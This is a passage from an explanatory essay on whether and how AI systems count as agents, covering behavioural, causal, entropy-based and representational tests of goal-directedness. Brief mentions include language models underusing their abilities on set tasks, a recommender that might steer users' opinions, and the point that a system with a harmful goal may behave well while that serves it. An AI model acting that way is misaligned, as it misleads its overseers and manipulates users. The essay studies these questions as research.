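This is true of intermediate goals, but a single agent also sets itself intermediate goals when it makes a plan, so this kind of autonomy does not require two agents. The final goal still comes from the person who assigned the task, so the pair would not be autonomous by Luck and d'Inverno's standard.

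The example shows that the choice of edge can hide where a goal came from. If an observer draws the edge around the second agent, its goal comes from outside, just as the payroll program's goal comes from its designer, but if they draw it around the pair, the same goal comes from inside. Miehling and colleagues add that the original instructions constrain the intermediate goals less and less as the chain of delegation grows. An observer who examines only the last copy in a long chain may find that it followed its instructions exactly, even if no person would have approved those instructions.

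## Can a test show whether a system is better described as an agent?

After drawing a boundary around a system, an observer must still decide how to describe what is inside it. Wooldridge and Jennings would call the system an agent if its simplest consistent description requires the intentional stance, but they gave no way to measure simplicity. Several researchers have since tried to replace the observer's judgement with a calculation or an experiment.

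*Agents and Devices* (Laurent Orseau, Simon McGregor McGill and Shane Legg) uses a system's behaviour to calculate the probability that it is an agent. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes changing the effects of a system's actions and checking whether its behaviour adapts. Both tests draw on Dennett's intentional stance, but they seem to give opposite results for some systems, including a trained program that plays Go.

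### Two explanations of the same behaviour

Orseau and colleagues consider a system that receives an input and returns an output at each time step. An observer can describe it as a *device* by stating a rule that turns inputs into outputs, such as "if the room is too cold, start heating". The observer can also describe it as an *agent* by stating a goal, such as "keep the room near the set temperature", and working out which outputs would best achieve it.

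Any system can be described as an agent or as a device, but one description is often much simpler. Someone could say that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, but they would still have to explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws are simpler. For a thermostat, the two descriptions are about equally simple. For AlphaGo's policy network, a neural network that plays Go well even without searching ahead, the agent description is much simpler. "It wants to win at Go" is very short, whereas a description of the network as a device would consist mostly of a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers.

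To turn this comparison into a probability, the observer needs to know how well each type of description predicts what the system does. There are many possible devices, so the observer takes a weighted average of their predictions, called a mixture. If device $d$ has weight $w_d$ and gives probability $d(y \mid x)$ to the outputs $y$ when the inputs are $x$, the device mixture is

$$M_d(y \mid x) = \sum_d w_d \, d(y \mid x).$$

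A second mixture, $M_g$, averages over agents with different goals. Orseau and colleagues give the two mixtures equal prior probability. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_d(y \mid x) + M_g(y \mid x)}.$$

The system is therefore probably an agent if goals predicted its behaviour better than rules did.

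### A triangle and four balloons

Orseau and colleagues tried the test on a triangle that moves around a grid containing walls and four coloured balloons. Treated as a device, the triangle responds only to its own last move and to what is in the cell ahead. There are four moves and six kinds of cell, which makes 24 contexts, and the device mixture has to learn separately how the triangle moves in each. When a context first occurs, the mixture gives each move a probability of 1/4. If the triangle has made the same move $n$ times in that context, and has made no other move there, the mixture gives that move a probability of $(n+1)/(n+4)$.

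Described as an agent, the triangle heads for one of the balloons by a shortest route, but makes mistakes at some unknown rate. For a given balloon, after $n$ correct moves and no mistakes, the probability that the next move is correct is $(n+1)/(n+2)$. The only unknowns in the agent mixture are which balloon the triangle is heading for and how often it makes mistakes. The mixture therefore predicts very well if the triangle is heading for a balloon, and usually badly if it isn't.

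The table gives each mixture's negative log likelihood, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the mixture assigned to the whole path. Lower values are better.

| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Device |
| Going straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | Agent |
| Reaching the blue balloon by a slow route | 83.53 | 72.04 | Agent |
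| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Device |
| Moving at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | Device, narrowly |

The difference between two scores can be converted into odds. For the path straight to the magenta balloon,

$$\frac{P(\text{agent})}{P(\text{device})} = \frac{M_g}{M_d} = e^{18.16 - 11.31} = e^{6.85} \approx 944.$$

The odds are about 944 to one that the triangle is an agent, a probability of 99.9%. For the circling path, they are more than 250 million to one in favour of a device. The device mixture scored almost the same on both paths, so the results differ because only one of the paths makes sense as the pursuit of a balloon.

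A system does not have to pursue its goal well to count as an agent. On the slow route, the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon, which was 36 steps away, yet the odds are about 98,000 to one in favour of an agent. Orseau and colleagues explain that the blue balloon is hard to reach, which makes up for the wasted steps.

The test compares only the kinds of device and agent in its mixtures, so it can strongly favor one even when neither describes the system well. On the random path, an observer who gave every move a probability of 1/4 would have scored $100 \ln 4 \approx 138.6$, which is better than either mixture. The test still gives a 92% probability that the triangle is a device.

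### How the observer's assumptions affect the result

In another trial, the triangle heads for the magenta balloon, turns round before reaching it, and goes to the green one. An observer who assumes that agents never change their goals calculates an agent score of 92.1 and a device score of 64.5. For this observer, the odds are about a trillion to one that the triangle is a device.

Orseau and colleagues also tried an agent mixture that lets the goal change, because earlier research had found that people often switch goals partway along a path. This mixture assigns a probability of $1/(t+1)$ to a switch at time $t$. The agent score falls to 30.3, and the odds become about 700 trillion to one that the triangle is an agent. The triangle's path is the same in both calculations, so the result changed only because the observer allowed for a different type of agent.

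The result also depends on which goals the agent mixture includes. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say that the wall-following triangle "wants to avoid walls", but that this impression fades once one knows the simple rule. However, their mixture included only the four balloons as goals. The agent score of 45.55 therefore shows that the triangle was not heading for a balloon, but leaves open whether modelling it as an agent trying to avoid walls would have predicted its path well.

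The equal prior probabilities are also an assumption. An observer who expected only one system in a thousand to be an agent would start at odds of 999 to one against. The straight path to the magenta balloon would bring those odds to roughly even.

Orseau and colleagues consider a more general version that doesn't require choosing a short list of rules and goals. It includes every device that a computer program can describe, and gives a program of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so that shorter descriptions count for more. But such a program can contain a goal and a method for working out how to achieve it, so any agent can be described as a device by adding a fixed number of bits, equal to the length of the planning method.

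Penalising programs that take a long time to run weakens this effect but creates the opposite problem. The planning in agent descriptions is not penalised, so "everything may look like an agent". Orseau and colleagues suggest compensating by penalising goals more heavily, for example by giving a goal of $\ell$ bits a weight of $2^{-2\ell}$. The result therefore depends partly on how heavily the observer penalises computation. Dennett's alien, who could compute every physical cause, would presumably penalise it very little.

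### Changing what the actions do

Kenton and colleagues define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world in a different way. For example, a firm that sets its prices to maximise profit would probably change them if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent by this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

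Their simplest example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses to go left or right, but there is ice on the ground. It moves in the chosen direction with probability $p = 0.75$ and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability $q = 0.9$ and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is

$$pq + (1-p)(1-q) = 0.75 \times 0.9 + 0.25 \times 0.1 = 0.70.$$

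If it chooses left, its chance is 0.30, so it should go right.

Suppose an experimenter changes $q$ to 0.1, so that the cheese is usually on the left. The mouse then has a 0.30 chance of getting cheese if it goes right and a 0.70 chance if it goes left. A mouse that wants cheese and knows about the change will go left. It should also go left if $q$ stays at 0.9 but $p$ falls to 0.25, because it would then usually slip to the right.

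The mouse can only adapt if it can find out about the change. Kenton and colleagues distinguish ordinary variables, such as the mouse's position in one trial, from *mechanism variables*, which specify how each ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for the mouse's position is $p$, the mechanism for getting the cheese is $q$, and the mechanism for the mouse's choice is its decision rule. Changing $q$ means changing the cheese's usual location across all trials, so that the mouse can learn about it. If the experimenter moves the cheese in just one trial, after the mouse has settled on a rule, the mouse has no opportunity to adapt.

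If the mouse's decision rule changes when $q$ changes, the experimenter can check why by making the mouse's choice have no effect on where it ends up. If the rule then stops changing with $q$, it had changed before because of what the choice would bring about, which makes the choice a decision.

A similar check separates goals from means. If the mouse's position no longer affects whether it gets cheese, the mouse stops adapting to how slippery the ice is, so its position is only a means. The mouse adapts to changes in $q$ even though getting the cheese has no further effects in this model, so the procedure labels the cheese as the goal.

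### What the theorem guarantees

Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure correctly identifies which variables are decisions, which are goals and which belong to the same agent. The proof depends on five assumptions:

- Each connected group of decisions and goals belongs to a single agent and contains at least one decision and one goal.
- Agents choose optimally in every situation, whatever mechanisms the experimenter changes.
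- Agents always break ties between equally good decision rules in the same way.
- Only decisions adapt because of their later effects.
- The experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way, and the agents can find out about it.

The theorem guarantees that the experiment correctly describes any system that meets these assumptions. But a real animal or program may not meet them, and the second assumption is hard to satisfy. A real mouse might take weeks to adapt to a change in the ice, or never adapt fully. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds decisions, but it may also wrongly label other variables as decisions.

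Kenton and colleagues also describe cases that violate the first assumption. In one, a robot helps a person whose preferences it cannot observe directly, and both have the same goal. The procedure assigns all their decisions to one agent.

### The thermostat, with and without its designer

Suppose someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room. The thermostat will still switch the heater on when the room is cold, so Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is not an agent. But if its designers had known about the change, they would probably have designed it differently. The thermostat together with the process that created it is therefore an agent.

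The same applies to programs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards. After training, developers often freeze the learned policy. The frozen policy generally won't adapt if its actions start to have different effects, so it is not an agent by this definition. Retraining it in the changed environment would produce a different policy, so the training process is an agent. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that created them.

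The mail clerk is a harder case, because it keeps learning but does so by watching its user. If the command to file a message started to delete it instead, the program would keep using that command until the user's behaviour changed. It probably isn't an agent on its own, but it might be one if the observer treats the user as part of the system.

A language model with frozen weights is also hard to classify. Kenton and colleagues count humans as agents partly because people usually adapt when someone tells them that their actions will have different consequences. A language model told the same thing in a prompt may well act differently too. In Wooldridge's notation, however, its policy is a function of everything it has perceived, including the prompt, and that function has not changed. Whether the model counts as adapting its policy therefore depends on whether the observer treats the prompt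 as an ordinary input or as a way of telling the model that a mechanism has changed.

### Two agents or one

Many reinforcement learning programs have two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that predicts how much reward each action will bring. The actor tries to choose the action that the critic rates highest, while the critic tries to make its predictions match the actual rewards. Kenton and colleagues find two agents when their model includes the actor's and critic's separate goals. When they leave out the details of how the two parts interact, they find a single agent that tries to influence the reward, and they accept both descriptions as accurate.

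However, they consider a third description wrong, one that treats the critic as the only agent and the actor as part of its environment. An analyst who used it would conclude that the system is not trying to influence the reward, because the critic's only goal is to make accurate predictions. This mistake matters for safety because the analyst would miss ways the program might try to obtain reward.

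Another example shows why it can matter how a component was built. Researchers had proposed that a content recommender should aim for clicks predicted by a model of its user, not for actual clicks, so that it would have no reason to change the user's opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build such models from records of user behavior. If people began to react differently to recommendations, the predictions would change, and so would the recommender's policy. By the causal test, the recommender could therefore be influencing people's opinions in a goal-directed way.

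The observer's choice of variables also affects which ones count as decisions or goals. Suppose a designer draws a blueprint for a thermometer, a factory makes it, and the thermometer gives correct readings. If the model includes all three variables, the blueprint is the decision and correct readings are the goal. If the observer leaves out the blueprint, the thermometer becomes the decision. If they leave out the readings instead, the thermometer becomes the goal. Kenton and colleagues accept this and describe a choice of variables as a frame for modeling the system.

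### Where the two tests disagree

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to the device-agent test. The first is that it doesn't work for systems with very few possible behaviours, because the description of what they do is already too short to compress. The mouse shows the problem clearly. Suppose the mouse always goes right, the cheese is usually there, and an observer builds both mixtures as Orseau and colleagues did, with cheese as the only possible goal and a single context for the device. After $n$ trials, both mixtures give the mouse's behaviour a probability of

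$$\frac{1}{n+1}.$$

The probability that the mouse is an agent therefore stays at exactly 50%, even after a million trials. In the causal test, researchers move the cheese, which can show whether the mouse is an agent.

Their second objection is that the device-agent test is based only on what a system actually does, so it can misclassify a lucky system as an agent. Their example is the rock that blocks the pipe. A coincidence large enough to produce this error would be very unlikely in a grid with many possible paths, but evolution and engineering regularly produce systems that suit one environment well and cannot adapt to another.

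AlphaGo's policy network is such a system. If someone reversed the rules so that the player with less territory won, the frozen network would presumably keep trying to surround territory. The causal test therefore suggests that it is not an agent, although Orseau and colleagues say it strongly invites the intentional stance. Assuming that the network wants to win predicts its moves well in an ordinary game, and knowing that it won't adapt helps someone who plans to change the rules.

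The device-agent test has a practical advantage because it needs only a record of behaviour. The causal test requires someone to change how the world works and wait for the system to respond. This is often easy in a simulation but could be expensive or dangerous elsewhere.

### From a verdict to a score

Both tests classify systems as agents or non-agents, though the first attaches a probability. In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) instead measure how strongly a system's behaviour is directed towards a goal. Two of them had also worked on the causal test, which they criticise for not defining what makes something a mechanism variable. A diagram of the same mouse and cheese can include mechanism variables or leave them out, and the test finds an agent only when they are included.

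Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares two predictions of what a system will do. One assumes that it chooses at random. The other, $\pi_\beta$, assumes that it tends to choose actions with higher expected utility, where the number $\beta$ specifies how strong that tendency is. For one decision with $k$ options,

$$\text{MEG} = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}\left[\log \pi_\beta(\text{action}) - \log \tfrac{1}{k}\right],$$

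where the average is over what the system actually does. For several decisions, the measure adds up the differences.

MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse that can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right. If it goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best goal-based prediction also gives that action a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is $-0.50$, compared with $-0.69$ for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options, and a mouse that chooses at random scores zero. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well.

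MacDermott and colleagues also ran simulations in a 4-by-10 grid, where an agent has to reach a corner without going over a cliff. Wind pushes it towards the cliff with probability 0.3. With one goal square, the optimal policy scored 37.8. When they extended the goal region to two, three or four squares, the score fell to between 16.8 and 21.4. More policies do well when the goal is easier to reach, so success is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it.

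They then repeated the measurement without specifying a goal and used a neural network to search for the utility function that best predicted the behaviour. The score stayed between 32 and 36 for every size of goal region. With a larger region, the optimal policy still went to the nearest goal squares, so the network could predict the behaviour better by assuming that only those squares mattered. A high score therefore doesn't show that the observer has found the goal a designer intended.

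Like the device-agent test, MEG does not work well for systems that suit the conditions in which they are observed but would not adapt to others. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge its main drawback, that a score may not hold in new conditions, and suggest also measuring MEG after deliberately changing the environment, as the causal test does. The score also depends heavily on which variables are treated as possible goals. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if its own actions count as a possible goal. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is towards the text it produces would not be very informative.

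### Measuring how hard a language model tries

A language model's goals are also difficult to infer from its behaviour. An observer can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and work out what it believes from what it does. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that both the beliefs and the goals of language models are often uncertain, so many combinations of the two may fit the same behaviour.

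Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, avoid part of this problem by giving the model a goal in the prompt. They then measure how fully it uses its abilities to achieve that goal:

$$\text{goal-directedness} = \frac{\text{actual result} - \text{random result}}{\text{best result its abilities allow} - \text{random result}}.$$

In one task, a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two of several blocks. The blocks are between 5 and 10 cm high, and each measurement of a block has a typical error of 10%, but the model may measure any number of times. Suppose that towers of two randomly chosen blocks average 15 cm, that the model could average 18 cm given how well it can measure, and that its towers actually average 17 cm. Its score is then $(17-15)/(18-15)$, or about 0.67. A model that measures badly can still score 1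 if its towers are, on average, as tall as its measurements allow.

Everitt and colleagues gave each model a separate task, estimating the height of a single block, to find out what its abilities allow. They used its errors to simulate 10,000 towers. They tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in March and April 2025, with 30 runs of each task for three, four and five blocks.

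No model fully used its abilities on the tower task, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. Every model took fewer measurements of each block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

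To check whether the models simply became less accurate as the conversation grew longer, Everitt and colleagues led the Gemini models through the steps one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better than when they had to manage the whole task themselves, so length did not fully explain their weaker performance on the whole task. The ranking of the models also stayed roughly the same across tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable about a model. All eight models have since been superseded, so the results are weak evidence of how hard current models try.

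A low score doesn't show that a model is less of an agent. Everitt and colleagues measure only how well it pursues the goal in the prompt, and developers may also have trained it to give short answers or finish quickly. A model that measures each block only once could be pursuing one of those other goals very effectively. Conversely, a thermostat that always switches at the right temperature would presumably score 1, because it fully uses the only ability it has. The score is useful for comparing systems that an observer has already decided to describe as pursuing a goal.

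### A key with no door

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the language model GPT-OSS-20B in mazes. The model received the whole maze as text and had to reach a goal square one move at a time. They compared its moves with those on the shortest routes, using 10 random mazes for each combination of five sizes and six wall densities.

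The model made more mistakes in larger mazes and in mazes with more walls. Arghal and colleagues found no statistically significant change in its performance when they rotated or reflected a maze, or swapped the start and the goal. This suggests that the model responded to the structure of a maze rather than its appearance.

They then added a key and a locked door. When the model needed the key to open the door, it collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When they removed the door, the key was useless, but the model still picked it up in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. In mazes with two equally short routes, one of which passed a useless key, it picked up the key 67.3% of the time. It reached the goal in 71.4% of these runs, compared with 75.5% when there was no key.

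An observer could explain the detours in at least two ways. The model may have acquired a habit of picking up keys, perhaps from descriptions of games in its training data, or it may treat the key as a second goal. The first explanation describes the model as a device and the second describes it as an agent, and success rates alone don't distinguish between them.

Arghal and colleagues also note that a system that fails a behavioural test may lack ability rather than a goal, and that a system with a harmful goal may behave well for as long as that serves its purpose. They cite *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025), which argues that behavioural measures fail when goals are vague or underspecified, when there is uncertainty, and when several agents interact.

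### Looking for beliefs inside the system

If behaviour doesn't settle the question, an observer can examine a system's internal states. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) specifies the conditions those states must meet for a system to count as a rational agent. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is the problem of choosing actions to earn as much reward as possible without seeing the full state of the world.

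In Biehl and Virgo's account, an observer interprets each internal state of a machine as a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for the possible states of the world. They call the machine and the interpretation together an agent if two conditions hold. When the machine receives an input, its next internal state must represent the belief that Bayes' rule would produce, and its output must always be the best action given its current belief.

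They give an example based on a decision problem that the researcher Edward Sondik published in 1978. The machine's internal state is a number $m$ between 0 and 1, which the observer interprets as the probability that the world is in state 1 and not state 2. Suppose $m = 0$, so that the machine is certain of state 2. It takes action 1, after which the world is equally likely to be in either state. It then receives an input that has a probability of 1/5 in state 1 and 3/5 in state 2. By Bayes' rule, the probability of state 1 should now be

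$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac15}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac15 + \tfrac12 \times \tfrac35} = \frac14.$$

The machine changes $m$ to $15/(6m+20) - 1/2$, a formula that makes no reference to Bayes' rule. When $m = 0$, this also gives 1/4, so the interpretation passes this check. Biehl and Virgo report that it passes all the others.

This test does not compare how well two descriptions predict or consider how the machine came to exist. It doesn't even require the beliefs to be true, because a machine can reason consistently about a world quite different from its own. But it also seems to count very simple machines as agents. An observer can interpret a machine that always gives the same output as believing in a world with only one state, where that output earns the most reward. Under this interpretation, the machine always does the right thing, like Russell and Norvig's clock.

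The test is very strict for complicated systems because it requires exact Bayesian reasoning and optimal actions. Biehl and Virgo exclude approximate reasoning to keep the definition simple, and they don't claim that all agents are rational or have beliefs and goals.

Arghal and colleagues trained *probes*, small programs that try to read particular information from a network's internal activity, to find out whether GPT-OSS-20B represented a maze it was navigating. The probes recovered plans several moves long and a rough map of approximately where the model and the goal were. The model's internal activity contained more information about the layout before it reasoned in words, and more about the next move afterwards. Its actions were broadly consistent with the map.

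This is better evidence that the model was pursuing the goal than its success rate alone, because some of its mistakes may have been sensible moves on an inaccurate map. The model would still fail Biehl and Virgo's test if the observer assumed that only reaching the goal square mattered, since it sometimes went towards a visible key it did not need. An observer who assumed that the key also had some value to the model could count some of those moves as optimal.

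## Does agency depend on the observer's choices?

Orseau and colleagues' verdict on the triangle that switched balloons depended on whether the observer assumed agents can change their goals. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that every judgement about agency depends on such choices.

Abel and colleagues, nearly all of whom work at Google DeepMind, approach the question from reinforcement learning. They adapt the account of agency in *Defining Agency* (2009) by Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde. In the adapted version, an agent has a boundary that separates it from its surroundings, is the source of its own actions, has goals or norms, and adapts its behaviour to pursue them. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer has to make a choice before checking for each property, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*. Since agency requires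 all four properties, whether a system has agency depends on the frame.

The paper presents this as a philosophical argument and offers neither a mathematical definition of a reference frame nor a formal proof, though its authors suspect that the pieces for both already exist. It also calls the observer's choices "arbitrary", which is a separate claim that needs its own support.

### Relative and arbitrary

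Velocity depends on the choice of reference frame, but once a frame is chosen, its value is a matter of fact. Suppose a passenger walks forward at 5 km/h through a train travelling at 100 km/h. The passenger's velocity is 5 km/h relative to the carriage and 105 km/h relative to the track. A person who says 40 km/h is wrong in both frames.

Velocity is therefore *relative*, meaning that its value varies with the frame. But the choice of frame is often not *arbitrary*, because there is a good reason to prefer one to another. For example, the carriage is the better frame for working out when the passenger will reach the dining car, and the track is better for working out when the passenger will reach the next town.

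If agency is like velocity, there can still be a fact about whether a system is an agent, as long as the question specifies a frame. Abel and colleagues' main claim is therefore weaker than claim (c), that there is no further fact about whether something is an agent. Whether the choices are also arbitrary is a separate question for each property.

### Where the system ends

Abel and colleagues borrow the physicist Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick. The stick could count as part of the person or part of the environment, depending on what the person is doing. Someone feeling their way across a dark room uses the stick much as they would use a hand.

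Abel and colleagues take a more technical example from Jiang's *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (2019). A program learns to play a video game from images of the screen. The images are large, so programmers commonly shrink them before passing them to a neural network. One can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or as part of the agent. Abel and colleagues note that one can also draw the boundary inside the network, so that the agent consists of only the last few layers.

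Where the observer draws the boundary between agent and environment affects which policy is optimal. Suppose a tiny arrow on the screen shows which door is safe, but disappears when the image is shrunk. If the shrinking is part of the agent, the agent receives the full image, and the optimal policy is to follow the arrow. If the shrinking is part of the environment, the agent never receives the arrow, and the optimal policy is to pick whichever door is safe more often. The same program could therefore be optimal under the second description and far from optimal under the first.

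Jiang gives an even simpler case. A program faces one of two situations with equal probability and has only one possible action, which earns a reward of 1 in the first situation and 0 in the second. The program cannot tell the situations apart, so it always predicts a reward of 0.5. This prediction is wrong in both situations if an analyst describes the problem as having two, but exactly right if the analyst describes it as one situation with a random reward. The program earns 0.5 on average either way, but a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5 under the second description and only at least −0.5 under the first.

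Some quantities stay the same. Moving the boundary doesn't change what the learning algorithm does, or the average score that a given policy earns from the start of the game. Jiang uses this to write a version of the theorem whose assumptions and guarantees do not depend on the boundary. (Abel and colleagues cite one of Jiang's propositions as evidence that important quantities depend on the boundary. That proposition is actually about whether data can confirm a theoretical assumption, but Jiang does list such quantities elsewhere in the paper.)

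The observer has to choose a boundary, but usually has reasons for the choice. A programmer deciding whether to stop shrinking the images should count the shrinking as part of the agent, because the question is whether a different agent would play better. One could also object that a new boundary picks out a different system, as pointing at the train rather than the passenger does. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that their argument doesn't rest on the boundary alone.

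In *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023) define an agent as a system that processes information and models its surroundings, in the minimal sense of sorting what it receives into categories. A thing without parts has no structure to hold a model, so an atom could qualify if an observer describes it as several particles, but not if the observer treats it as a single indivisible thing. They call the account "eminently perspectival", but they also say that which systems satisfy the definition is an empirical question.

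### Where an action starts

When a wrecking ball knocks over a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, even if we describe falling as the wall's action. When a bird flaps its wings, the action seems to come from the bird. Abel and colleagues argue that an observer can draw this distinction only after choosing which causal variables to include. They cite Kenton and colleagues, who had acknowledged that their own test depends on this choice.

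In *Agency in Physics* (2020), the physicist Carlo Rovelli writes that agency refers to "a manner of description" of events. For example, air warms when it is compressed, whether by a person pushing a piston or by wind driving it down a mountain. Either the person or the wind can be the "agent" in a description of the air, because the description starts there and leaves out whatever made them act. Every physical system has earlier causes, so whoever describes it has to decide where to stop tracing them.

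But Rovelli thinks agency is more than a way of speaking. He focuses mainly on agents that can choose between alternatives, such as a person deciding whether to open a door. A choice among $N$ alternatives produces $\log_2 N$ bits of information, and he argues that this requires an increase in entropy. In his simple model, the agent can choose only if it is hotter than the world it acts on. An observer can choose which variables to describe, but not whether there is a temperature difference.

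An observer can also choose variables badly. In *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, a preprint about small simulated worlds, Tsiokos (2026) measures in bits how much a system's choices can change what happens outside it. One simulated system follows a fixed schedule that it does not control. If the modeller wrongly treats the schedule as the system's choice, the measure gives 1 bit, as if the system were free to pick between two options. Under the correct model it gives 0. Tsiokos accepts that the measure depends on the time horizon and on what counts as outside, but denies that this makes it an "arbitrary observer effect".

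### Which goals count

The third property gives Abel and colleagues their best argument for arbitrariness. Suppose somebody observes a system and tries to work out what reward it is pursuing. One candidate is a reward function $R$ that is zero whatever happens. Every policy $\pi$ then has the same expected total,

$$\mathbb{E}_\pi\!\left[\sum_t R(s_t, a_t)\right] = 0,$$

so every policy maximises it. The zero reward function fits anything that a system could possibly do.

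Less trivial goals can be nearly as empty. Abel and colleagues imagine a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20°C. One could say that doing so is its goal, or even that a rock has the goal of "convincing all observers that it is a rock". To distinguish meaningful goals from meaningless ones, the observer needs another principle, such as preferring simpler reward functions or asking, as Dennett does, whether the description is useful.

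There are good reasons to exclude at least the emptiest goals. In *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) point out that a constant utility function yields no real predictions, so none can be false. They therefore define a *non-trivial* agent as one whose decision rule differs between at least two possible settings of the rest of the world. The broken thermostat fails this condition whatever goal an observer gives it. An ordinary thermostat also fails if its designer is not part of the system, for the same reason that it fails Kenton and colleagues' test.

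A similar problem arises when an observer attributes beliefs to a system. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that whenever a system succeeds at a regulation task, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its environment and updating them. They stress that the observer imposes these beliefs from outside and that the resulting model may be trivial, so the theorem does not guarantee that the interpretation is informative.

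Excluding trivial goals still leaves many others. A person who always carries an umbrella may want to stay dry, or may like umbrellas. More observations would help, but Orseau and colleagues' results also depended on how heavily they penalised complicated goals, and an observer cannot determine by experiment which penalty to use. The observer's choice is therefore partly arbitrary, although much less so than the zero reward function suggests.

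### What counts as adapting

For the fourth property, Abel and colleagues quote Lotfi Zadeh, a systems theorist who wrote in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A thermostat starts heating a room at 17°C and stops at 23°C. It adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if only a change in its rule counts, because it always responds to the same temperatures in the same way.

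This looks more like an ambiguity in the word "adapt" than a choice of frame. Two people who disagree about whether the thermostat adapts can agree that its output changes and that its rule doesn't. Similarly, moving the cut-off for "tall" changes what the word means, and so who counts as tall, but not anyone's height. Deciding how meaningful a goal must be seems to be the same kind of choice.

The mail clerk illustrates Abel and colleagues' argument better than the thermostat does. After it stores a new example, it may treat the next message differently. One observer could say that its rule has changed, and another that it is following the same rule with a larger memory. Both know exactly how the program works, but they disagree about where its memory ends and its rule begins, which the code does not determine.

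Abel and colleagues leave open how to choose a reference frame. They suggest that one could turn Dennett's view into a principle for selecting frames that predict or explain well. If such a principle works, calling the choice arbitrary is misleading. They may use "arbitrary" to mean only that the system doesn't determine the choice, which is also true of the frame used to measure velocity.

### When a country is an agent

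Jørgensen and colleagues formalise one part of the frame, the level at which an observer describes a system, though they do not prove Abel and colleagues' claim. In their account, for a group of agents to count as a single agent, the simpler description must give the same results as the detailed one, including when somebody intervenes on the system.

The researchers illustrate this with a simulation of five countries and 1,000 citizens. Each country votes on how much to pollute. Citizens vary in how much they gain from their own country's pollution and how much they lose from the world's total. The detailed model treats every citizen as a player, while the simpler model treats only the five countries as players, each with its own goal. The researchers changed the citizens' preferences, as a tax might, and tested how well the simpler model predicted the new pollution levels. For comparison,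 they calculated the error from assuming that pollution levels would stay the same.

| How a country decides | Error if countries are agents | Error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Vickrey-Clarke-Groves voting, which charges voters for the effect of their votes on others | 0.062 | 1.254 |
| Median vote | 0.142 | 1.248 |
| One citizen, picked at random, decides | 5.077 | 4.645 |

Treating countries as agents worked very well under the first two systems and was worse than useless under the third. Some of the error under the third system probably comes from not knowing which citizen will decide. The simulation is deliberately simple, and Jørgensen and colleagues present it as a proof of concept. But it shows how agency can depend on a choice without being up to the observer. The researchers chose to describe countries instead of citizens, but how well that description predicted was not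 up to them.

They also prove that if each part of a system has a fixed rule that never responds to changes elsewhere, no accurate higher-level description can turn the parts into a non-trivial agent. This result applies to descriptions that can reproduce the effects of interventions and keep all the information on which the supposed decision depends. For example, describing a hundred broken thermostats as a group under these conditions would not make them an agent.

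Jørgensen and colleagues also prove a result about the actor-critic programs that Kenton and colleagues had described both as two agents and as one. They show that, for a program that makes a single decision, the one-agent description is a valid simplification of the two-agent description. A definite rule therefore relates the two descriptions, much as one can convert a velocity from the carriage's frame to the track's. Nobody has yet given such a rule for agency's reference frames in general.

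### Systems that draw their own boundaries

Abel and colleagues took their properties from a paper by Barandiaran and colleagues, who reach almost the opposite conclusion. They hold that a genuine agent defines its own boundary and norms, so an observer has to discover them.

Barandiaran and colleagues contrast this with a "workplace" made up of a table, pen, paper, computer and lamp. These objects form a unit only because somebody finds it convenient to group them. They say people usually call robots agents for similarly weak reasons: a robot's parts are physically attached, and it does something its designer considers useful.

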